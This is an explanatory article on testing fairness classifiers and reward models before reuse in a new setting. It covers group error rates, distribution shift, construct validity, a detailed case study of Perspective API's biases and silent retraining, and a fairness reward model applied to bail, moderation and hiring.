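# Validating fairness classifiers and reward models before use in a new setting

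## What bias filters do and how their errors are measured

A bias filter is a classifier or reward model whose score determines which text, image or decision a system keeps, blocks, down-weights or rewards. Developers of language models use bias filters to remove abusive pages from training data, to block a chatbot's reply before a user reads it, and to steer a model away from prejudiced answers during training. A filter's developers collect texts, have people or another model label them, train the filter on those labels and test it on more texts from the same source. Other developers then download the filter and use it on different data, such as comments from another platform, text in another dialect, or court records from another state. Local validation means testing the filter on data from the new setting before relying on it.

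### Scores, thresholds and reward models

A classifier takes an item and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. For a bias filter, a higher score means the item is more likely to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. Lowering the threshold catches more of the harmful items but also flags more of the harmless ones. Unless the scores separate the two kinds perfectly, every threshold misses some harmful items or flags some harmless ones.

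A reward model also returns a single number, this time for a prompt and an output together, but it usually learns from comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. An annotator reads two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer adds a small layer to a language model so that it produces one number, r, and trains it to give the chosen output a higher number than the rejected one. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1950s statistics for paired comparisons:

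$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected})}}$$

The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the annotator's chosen output scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen output's score relative to the rejected one's.

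Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and should not treat the raw score as an absolute quantity. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) do not compare score gaps across the 27 models they tested because each model has its own scale.

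The comparisons are also opinions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators work under instructions, time pressure and the assumptions of their own culture, and two reasonable people may disagree. Some annotators prefer the longer answer because it looks more helpful, or the confident one even when it is wrong. A reward model trained on their choices learns those preferences too.

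### Five uses, and what one error costs in each

A filter may give a high harm score to a harmless sentence in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. The consequences depend on how the developer uses the score.

One use is cleaning training data. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open multilingual language model, reports scoring web documents in nine languages for toxicity and dropping the top-scoring 5% in each language. Because this cut is by rank, if only 1% of the documents in some language were toxic, at least four in five of the dropped ones would be harmless. Losing one AAL sentence this way does almost no harm. If the error is systematic, though, the dialect becomes rarer in the corpus before the model is trained, users see no refusal they could report, and putting the text back means more training. It is less clear how often this happens.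 *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, describes the same mechanism for slang terms. But when it checked Dolma, an open training corpus, toxicity scores had no significant correlation with how well a model trained on Dolma fitted the slang, while the scores of the corpus's quality filter did. This correlation comes from one small model, so it gives some reason to suspect the quality filter but doesn't show that toxicity filters in general are free of the problem.

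Filters also block outputs. A guardrail model is a classifier that labels prompts or outputs safe or unsafe while a system is running. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) gives Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API as examples. Both sort text into fixed categories such as hate speech and self-harm, and block or flag violations in real time. When a guardrail wrongly blocks safe text, one user sees the refusal immediately and can rephrase or complain, and the developer can move the threshold. A missed threat is more serious here than in data cleaning, because it reaches a reader, whereas one bad page among billions probably changes very little.

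A gentler use is to re-weight candidate answers. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a model to score how free of bias a piece of reasoning is, using single reasoning steps labeled biased or unbiased instead of pairs. A language model writes several lines of reasoning about a question, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Each line's answer counts as a vote, with more weight given to reasoning that scores as fairer. A wrong score can decide the outcome for the defendant when the vote is close, but has no effect when nearly all the lines agree.

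When the score serves as the training reward, training can reinforce the reward model's errors. The language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm repeatedly makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes the risk that a reward model sensitive to style can push training toward "familiar" phrasing instead of quality. Lambert shows that subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected training update unchanged, so an equal penalty on every answer to an AAL prompt does no harm in training. The penalty does harm when some candidate answers are in AAL and others are not, because training then makes the AAL answers rarer. If a developer used the same reward model to clean data with one fixed threshold, even an equal penalty would delete AAL conversations in large numbers.

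Finally, researchers use filters to grade other models. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts that HELM, a suite of benchmarks for language models, relies on Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. This use doesn't remove anyone's text, but a model that answers in AAL would look more toxic than one that does not, and people who use the ranking to choose models would be less likely to pick it.

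A good test result for one use can be a poor guide to another. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask a reward model to pick the one right output out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with how well each model picked the best of 16 candidate answers on tasks such as math and coding. They then used 17 reward models as training rewards. The benchmark roughly identified the weak ones, but decent and good reward models, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, led to about equally good language models. Some top scorers barely helped when they were built on a different base model from the one being trained. These tasks have little to do with bias, but there is no clear reason why bias scores would carry over any better.

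### Counting errors by group

Most evidence about bias filters consists of a table of counts. In an invented example, a filter checks 1,000 comments, and human readers have labeled 10% of the comments in each dialect as harmful.

| | Standard American English | AAL | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, flagged | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Harmful, missed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless, flagged | 36 | 27 | 63 |
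| Harmless, passed | 684 | 153 | 837 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 84.5% | 91.7% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% | 7% |

The filter's overall accuracy is 91.7%, only slightly better than the 90% that a filter would get by never flagging anything. The true positive rate is the share of harmful comments that the filter flags, and it is 80% in both dialects. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, which is 36 of 720 (5%) in Standard American English and 27 of 180 (15%) in AAL. A harmless comment is therefore three times as likely to be flagged if it is in AAL. This difference has little effect on the overall figures because only a fifth of the comments are in AAL.

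Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same for every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced it and a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. A perfect filter satisfies both conditions. The filter in the table satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds.

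Equal opportunity may be a poor fit for bias filters. Hardt and colleagues had cases like lending in mind, where the "positive" outcome is the good one, and equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting it regardless of group. In a bias filter, the positive class is harmful text, so equal opportunity only requires the filter to catch harmful text at the same rate across groups. It doesn't cover the people a wrong flag hurts most, those who wrote something harmless. The false positive rate is the relevant measure for them because it shows how often harmless text is flagged.

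The repair sets a different threshold for each group, sometimes with a random element, and leaves the underlying model unchanged. It requires knowing each item's group when the decision is made. A lender may have this information about an applicant, but it is often unavailable for anonymous comments in a moderation system.

Scores are calibrated if they match the actual rate of harm, so that, for example, about 70% of the items that score 0.7 are harmful. They are calibrated within groups if this holds for each group separately. The table shows only flags, not scores, but it allows a cruder check, which is to compare the share of flagged comments that are harmful in each group. That share is 64% in Standard American English (64 of 100) and 37% in AAL (16 of 43). A moderator who trusted every flag would be wrong about most of the flagged AAL comments.

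Fixing calibration generally does not fix the error rates, a result Hardt and colleagues credit to concurrent work by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. The cruder check, how often a flag is right, has the same limitation. Suppose 60 of the 200 AAL comments were harmful, and the filter flagged 48 of those along with 27 of the 140 harmless ones. A flag would now be right 64% of the time in both dialects, and the true positive rate would still be 80% in both. But the false positive rate for AAL would be 19%, nearly four times the other group's, and a developer could truthfully report both kinds of parity without mentioning that difference.

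### Three ways a new setting can differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a tool was built or tested on and the data it is used on. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Which test results still hold after a shift depends on which part of that distribution changes.

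Sometimes only the mix of texts, P(X), changes. Any given text would get the same label as before, so P(Y | X) does not change. If the filter in the table is moved to a platform with 800 AAL comments and 200 in Standard American English, and nothing else changes, the overall false positive rate rises from 7% to 13% and accuracy drops to 86.3%, while the rates within each dialect stay the same. This is a good reason to report results by group. If the new texts are of a kind the filter was never tested on, such as medical notes, the rates within each group can change too, and the old table does not show by how much.

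Prevalence, the share of items that are harmful, can also change. In the pure form of this shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not, so abuse becomes more or less common but reads the same. True and false positive rates stay the same because each is a share of the harmful items alone or of the harmless items alone. Equalized odds therefore still holds if the shift takes this pure form within every group. Calibration does not hold, and the share of flags that are correct changes. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the standard correction, which converts the old scores with Bayes' theorem once the new prevalence is known. For example, a calibrated score of 0.8 from a test set that was half harmful becomes about 0.17 where one item in twenty is harmful. The Apertus developers trained their toxicity classifiers on half-and-half sets. This problem does not affect their cut by rank, since the correction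 leaves the order of the scores unchanged, but it would affect a fixed threshold.

The hardest shift is a change in P(Y | X), where the same text gets a different label. A slur that a group has reclaimed may be friendly in that group's forum but abusive under a news article. Suppose AAL speakers reread the 20 AAL comments labeled "harmful" in the table and judge 10 of them harmless, including 8 that the filter had flagged. The filter's output has not changed, but its false positive rate for AAL is now 35 of 190, or 18%. Nobody could have calculated this new rate from the old scores. *Shift Happens* describes such shifts as generally hard to adapt to, because the relationship between text and label has changed in an unknown way. The user needs fresh labels from people who know the new setting.

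### Whether the score measures the right thing

All of these measures assume that the labels are correct. If the original annotators tended to read AAL as rude, the filter would learn the same tendency. Its mistaken flags would match the labels, so the false positive rate for AAL would look fine, and comparing flags with labels group by group would not reveal the error.

This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the concept it is said to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea from the social sciences into work on algorithmic fairness. One of its examples is a model that American health care providers used to pick patients for extra care. The model predicted future costs as a stand-in for future needs. Because Black patients had less access to care, they had cost less at the same level of need, and only 18% of the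 patients the model picked were Black. The model could predict costs very accurately and still fail to pick the patients with the greatest needs.

Jacobs and Wallach break validity into several checks, two of which matter especially for bias filters. A score has discriminant validity if it does not respond to things it should not measure. A toxicity score that rises because a sentence mentions being gay fails this check. A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same concept, but this check can mislead when the measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, would probably agree with other tools that also count arrests as crimes. Two toxicity classifiers trained on the same labels could likewise agree because they learned the same errors. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies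 this framework to language models that grade other models, and stresses that validity depends on context. Validity also comes in degrees, so a filter may measure its concept well enough on one website and too poorly on the next.

A model card is a short document published with a model that states its intended use, test results and limits. A prospective user would naturally look there for the model's error rates and for the texts, labels and groups used to measure them.

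Selbst and colleagues call it the "portability trap" when people fail to see that a technical solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. *A Review of Fairness* (2024) repeats their warning for anyone choosing a fairness measure. But some results still hold in a new setting, as the error rates did when only prevalence changed, so a user who ignored every outside test would lose real evidence. What, then, can a user in one setting learn from a test done in another?

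## Perspective API, a toxicity classifier used far beyond its design

Perspective API is an online service that scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw launched it as a free service in 2017, after working with Wikimedia on abusive comments. The New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb built it into their comment systems. By 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day, and it eventually covered 18 languages. The service closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for standalone tools like it and offers users no direct help in switching to another.

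Jigsaw designed Perspective to help people moderate comments. Researchers later used it to measure hate speech, rate politicians' tweets, clean training data and rank language models. Jigsaw and outside researchers published many tests of the tool, so readers can follow its results from one use to the next.

### What the score was trained to measure

Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments from online forums, including the New York Times and Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Between three and ten crowdworkers labeled each comment, according to *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025). Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that will probably make people leave the conversation.

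Under this definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to drive people away. In their 2026 review of the tool, Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation scheme let raters call a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rater could therefore mark an insult between friends that nobody minds as toxic, although the public definition excludes it. A publisher who had read only the definition would have expected a narrower filter than the one Jigsaw trained.

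It is also unclear how often toxic comments make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on the platforms. The same post may drive one reader away and keep another arguing, and a score based only on the text cannot reflect that difference.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Jigsaw normalized them against a dataset that was half toxic, and real comment sections have far fewer toxic comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) found that 8% of 1.8 million comments from online forums were toxic. If the scores were perfectly calibrated on the half-toxic set, then after the usual correction for a prevalence of 8%, a score of 0.7 would mean a 17% chance that a comment is toxic, and 0.9 would mean 44%.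 A score of 0.5, which many researchers used as their threshold, would mean 8%, the same as for a comment picked at random. This conversion is only a rough guide, because the scores do not reliably track prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators. A moderator could still use the scores to decide which comments to read first.

### Harmless sentences that name an identity

Jigsaw's own researchers published the tool's best-known failure in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). Early models gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man." The researchers traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly one comment in ten was toxic, more than half of the comments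 containing the word must have been toxic. A model with too few examples to learn the context could reduce its training errors by treating the word as evidence of toxicity.

Accuracy on an ordinary test set would barely reveal the problem, because harmless comments containing "gay" made up only about 0.2% of the data and a model could get every one of them wrong with little effect on its score. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote sentence templates and filled them with 51 identity terms, producing 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Whichever term fills the blank, a model should classify "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" as harmless and "I hate all ___" as toxic. This is a form of paired test, which compares the scores of items that differ only in a group feature.

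To fix this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, that contained the overrepresented terms. They balanced the additions by length because toxic comments tend to be short. They then added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. This total fell by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages raised it by 5%.

The remedy did little harm to the classifier's performance on ordinary comments. Dixon and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't require a threshold. An AUC of 1 means every such pair is in the right order, and random scoring would give about 0.5. The AUC on ordinary comments went from 0.960 to 0.959.

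A single AUC can't show which group a filter treats badly, or how. Borkan and colleagues therefore split the data into comments that mention a group (the subgroup) and all the others (the background), and calculated three AUCs:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the subgroup. A low value means that the filter cannot tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments. A low value points to false positives for the subgroup.
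- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless background comments with toxic subgroup comments. A low value points to missed abuse.

In an invented example with four comments per group, the background group's harmless comments score 0.1 and 0.3, and its toxic ones score 0.6 and 0.8.

| Subgroup | Harmless scores | Toxic scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
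| A: scores too high | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.85, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| B: scores too low | 0.05, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| C: scores mixed up | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For subgroup A, the harmless comment at 0.7 scores higher than the toxic background comment at 0.6, so one of the four BPSN pairs is in the wrong order. Separate thresholds would fix the problem for A and B, but not for C, because a harmless comment in C scores higher than a toxic one in the same group.

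None of the three AUCs detects a smaller shift, in which a group's harmless comments score somewhat higher than other harmless comments but still below every toxic one. Borkan and colleagues added two measures to detect it. The shift hardly affects a moderator with a well-placed threshold, but it would mislead a researcher who averages the scores, because conversations about that group would look more toxic than they are.

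Borkan and colleagues then compared the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model on the template sentences. In the first version, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word outscored a toxic background sentence more often than not. The subgroup AUC was 0.98, so testing only sentences with that word would have revealed almost nothing wrong. By the sixth version, which Jigsaw trained with the remedy from Dixon and colleagues, the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

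The improvement was smaller on real comments. Crowdworkers had labeled 450,000 of the 1.8 million comments by the identities mentioned, and both versions showed more bias on these comments than on the templates. The sixth version did better on most groups in comments under 100 characters, the length where Jigsaw had added the most data, but results across all lengths changed little. Results for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve even when the comments were short, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups. A good result on the template test was therefore weak evidence about longer comments, even within the tool's intended use.

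### Dialect, counter-speech and other people's datasets

Templates that swap identity words also miss differences in how people write. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that text with surface markers of African American Language tended to have higher toxicity ratings in several widely used hate-speech datasets. Annotators who knew a tweet was in the dialect were significantly less likely to label it offensive. Some labels must therefore have depended on whether the annotator knew this, and comparing a filter's flags with such labels would not reveal that the filter repeats their errors.

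Hartmann and colleagues list AAL among the kinds of text that Perspective flags disproportionately, but they could not say why. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments caused the disparity.

HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) tests a filter's abilities one by one. Its 3,728 test cases include negated sentences, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate and often repeat some of its wording. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) summarizes HateCheck's results for Perspective, which had fewer problems than academic models but struggled with all three categories. Perspective sometimes over-flagged particular groups but showed no systematic bias against any. HateCheck did not cover implicit hate, which relies on hints and stereotypes instead of slurs,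 or dialect, so its finding on group bias is not evidence about how Perspective treats AAL.

Any tool designed like Perspective would have difficulty scoring counter-speech. The service scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what, so a slur gets the same score whether it comes from a friend or a stranger.

In the 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues also tested Perspective and four commercial rivals on four datasets, each half hateful and half harmless. They ran the tests between March and August 2024. Perspective's results were:

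| Dataset | Kind of text | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Comments | Long comments, explicit abuse | 79% | 3% | 0.97 |
| HateXplain | Short posts, explicit abuse | 79% | 42% | 0.70 |
| SBIC | Real posts, implicit hate | 45% | 22% | 0.74 |
| ToxiGen | Partly machine-written, implicit hate | 25% | 1% | 0.83 |

Perspective's false positive rate ranges from 1% to 42%. Perspective did best on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw released and had labeled under Perspective's own guidelines. The creators of the other datasets gave their annotators other kinds of rules, so some of the drop in performance probably comes from different ideas of what counts as hate. The audit can't separate this from real difficulty with the text. A user would need to know the cause, because different text may call for a better model, while different labels may mean that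 the tool measures something the user did not want.

The AUC column helps show whether a new threshold would be enough. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts, but it ranked the texts fairly well and made almost no false positives, so a lower threshold would catch many more. On HateXplain, it ranked the texts poorly, so moving the threshold would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other.

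### Research findings that rested on the score

For their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers by searching three bibliographic databases and then following citations. In 83 of them, researchers used Perspective as a baseline for comparison with their own classifiers. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 critiqued the tool.

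Researchers use Perspective beyond its design partly out of habit. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023), a study of polarized posts on Twitter, adopts Perspective's definition of toxicity "given its extensive use in past studies." Using the same score as earlier studies makes results easier to compare, but it does not make the score valid for a new purpose.

The clearest example is research on political incivility. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) applied what it called a validated classifier to all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and reported a 23% increase in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list it among the papers that used the toxicity score to measure a different concept without acknowledging the mismatch.

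In 2025, Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coding of incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct. A filter would score 0.33 if it caught half of the uncivil tweets and a quarter of its flags were correct.

This does not refute the 23% increase. A score that is often wrong about single tweets can still track an average over many if its errors stay the same from year to year, but someone has to check that they do. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) describes a test of averages on a month of three American news programs. People perceived significant differences in civility between the programs, but Perspective could not reliably distinguish them. Its scores were mostly noise for speech that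 people rated between civil and borderline. The averages may work better for tweets, which are closer to online comments than television news is. The increase in Congress could well be real, but the toxicity score alone is weak evidence for it.

Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Talas and Hutchings that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each text, about 80 English words, and that Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention this limit. Anyone who submitted whole web pages to clean a training corpus would have kept or dropped each page based only on its opening lines. Scores were also inconsistent across languages. In one test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97, and other researchers found that German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages.

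Researchers working on language models often used Perspective's scores as training labels and then used Perspective again to evaluate the trained models. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. A model that had learned Perspective's errors would score well for reproducing them, so testing with Perspective could not have exposed those errors.

### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But users could not request an earlier version, and Jigsaw warned that it would not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how the retraining affected published results.

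Pozzobon and colleagues started with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences used to test whether language models continue a text in a toxic way. RealToxicityPrompts had used Perspective to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same texts again in February 2023, the top quarter held only about 5,200 sentences. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen by 49% according to the paper's text, or by 46% according to the counts in its table (21,744 before and 11,676 after). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

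Many of these changes were corrections. The toxicity score for the start of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several prompts full of obscenities rose from below 0.3 to above 0.5. The newer model was probably better, but old and new scores no longer measured the same thing, and the output didn't show which model had produced a score.

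The benchmark suite HELM compared toxicity scores collected at different times, because its maintainers scored each language model's outputs when they added the model and kept those scores. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models barely moved, so choosing a model from the top of the list would have been fairly safe, but comparisons further down were less reliable.

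New research methods could gain an unfair advantage in the same way. Newer versions of Perspective usually gave lower scores, so a new method would look better if researchers scored it themselves but copied the figures for older methods from earlier papers. The paper on UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, took its comparison figures from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than in the original comparison, even though its measure of worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

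Nobody will be able to repeat this exercise after December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so users can at least compare a replacement's scores with those Perspective gave in its final months. The query date is the only indication of which version of Perspective produced each score.

### Ten requirements and the replacements on offer

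Jigsaw made much of this criticism possible by publishing model cards, guidance on thresholds, training data and its own bias tests, and by running a public competition on the identity-term problem. It also advised against fully automatic moderation. In an evaluation on a representative sample of one day's tweets, Perspective detected hate speech poorly but outperformed the academic models. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors, which nobody can inspect as thoroughly.

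From the tool's failures they derive ten requirements for a successor, five technical and five about governance.

| Requirement | What a successor should provide | What went wrong with Perspective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducibility | Fixed versions that users can cite | Scores changed without notice |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Researchers used toxicity to stand for hate speech and incivility |
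| Contextuality | Input on who is speaking, who is the target and what came before | Counter-speech scored as hate |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree | Scores assumed a half-toxic world |
| Multilinguality | Separate test results for each language | Accuracy varied between languages |
| Independence | Open-source code, no single vendor, and separation from the systems it grades | One company controlled the tool, and it graded models trained on its own labels |
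| Transparency | Open weights, training data and annotation rules | Outsiders could measure bias but not trace it |
| Legitimacy | A definition written with affected communities, with their disagreements on record | Averaging hid disagreement |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits and published fixes | Systematic errors went undetected |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions | The service ends because one funder leaves |

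Some of these requirements conflict with each other. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that contextuality and transparency both require more personal data about writers, targets and annotators, and they do not estimate what any of the requirements would cost. Users would still need local labels even if the uncertainty requirement were met, because a score that reflects agreement among one set of annotators may not reflect agreement in another community.

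Hartmann and colleagues compared the existing alternatives with this list but did not test them. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so shares Perspective's concept of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its categories are fixed and the model behind its "latest" label can change. Guardrail models such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let the user write the definition in a prompt, which helps with context but makes the result depend on that prompt. None of these alternatives meets both the reproducibility and validity requirements.

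Researchers have tested some possible replacements for Perspective directly. In the 2025 audit, Amazon's service was more accurate than Perspective on Civil Comments (92% against 88%) and much more accurate on SBIC (80% against 60%). Google's Natural Language API flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, though only 200 of the 400 were hateful. Prompted language models looked promising in early tests, but the models tested are now old. *Critical Perspectives*, by Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins, introduced a benchmark of toxic language that classifiers tend to miss, compared Perspective with a prompted GPT-3, and found "troubling shortcomings" in Perspective. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) summarizes an evaluation in which proprietary models were 70% to 73% accurate, clearly outperforming Perspective, while the open-weight Llama 2 was only 63%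 accurate.

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) reports a more recent comparison, using posts by fans of otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. The posts come from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. COLD is a classifier for offensive language in Chinese.

| Tool | F1 on Weibo | F1 on Reddit | Accuracy on Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective API | 0.45 | 0.30 | 93% |
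| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.18 | 0.09 | 95% |
| COLD | 0.33 | 0.00 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt | 0.82 | 0.64 | 98% |

COLD detected none of the toxic Reddit posts and still reached 95% accuracy, because nearly all the posts were harmless. A platform that replaced Perspective with OpenAI's service because the service had higher accuracy would have caught 6% of the toxic Reddit posts instead of 39%. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, did far better than the dedicated filters, but its true positive rate also fell, from 80% on Weibo to 57% on Reddit.

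A prompted model can drift, as Perspective did, unless its user keeps to one version. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025), which also studies politicians' tweets, uses a more careful method. It defines incivility on a scale from 0 to 3, prints the full prompt, and gives the run date and the exact release of GPT-4.1 that scored the tweets. Another team can see what the score was supposed to measure and repeat the measurement for as long as OpenAI keeps that release available.

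## A fairness reward model applied to bail, moderation and hiring

Researchers often applied Perspective to a new task without first checking how it performed there. Hall and colleagues tested whether their fairness reward model, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, would work in new settings. They trained it to score reasoning for bias using multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, then applied it without retraining to predictions of reoffending, decisions about online comments, and biographies that stood in for job applications. Gaps in error rates between groups shrank in all three settings, with no significant loss of accuracy. This is probably the strongest evidence so far that one bias filter can work in many settings.

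### Training on stereotype questions

The training questions come from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote its 325 templates by hand, each about a documented stereotype in the United States, and expanded them into 58,492 questions. Each question offers three answers, two people and "unknown". In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old attend a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. Half of the questions give too little information to tell, so "unknown" is correct, and a model that picks the 78-year-old has relied on the stereotype. The other half add a sentence that settles the answer, sometimes in line with the stereotype and sometimes against it.

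Hall and colleagues had four Llama models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, reason step by step through 4,395 of these questions. The models reasoned through each question between 32 and 256 times, producing 255,000 individual steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled a step biased if it used a stereotype, made assumptions about people based on their group, or showed a preconception about a group. It labeled 53,500 steps (21%) biased and 201,500 unbiased.

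Finally, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce these labels. The model returns a number f(z) for each step z, and the logistic function σ converts it to a score between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for an unbiased step and y = 0 for a biased one, the loss for each step is:

$$-\,y\log\sigma(f(z)) - (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(f(z))\big)$$

The score estimates the probability that GPT-4o-mini would label a step unbiased, so it can be interpreted on its own, unlike the score of a reward model trained on pairs. If a step scores 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if GPT-4o-mini labeled the step unbiased and 2.30 if it labeled the step biased.

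### From step scores to a decision

To decide a new case, a language model writes 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The fairness reward model scores every step. The score of chain k is the mean over its T steps:

$$r_k = \frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\sigma\big(f(z_{k,t})\big)$$

A softmax turns the 32 chain scores into weights that add up to 1, and the answer with the largest total weight wins:

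$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}} \qquad\qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{k:\,a_k=a} w_k$$

The temperature τ controls how much the fairness scores affect each chain's weight in the vote. At a very high temperature, all chains have nearly the same weight, so the result is close to an ordinary majority vote. At a temperature close to zero, the highest-scoring chain has nearly all the weight and determines the answer.

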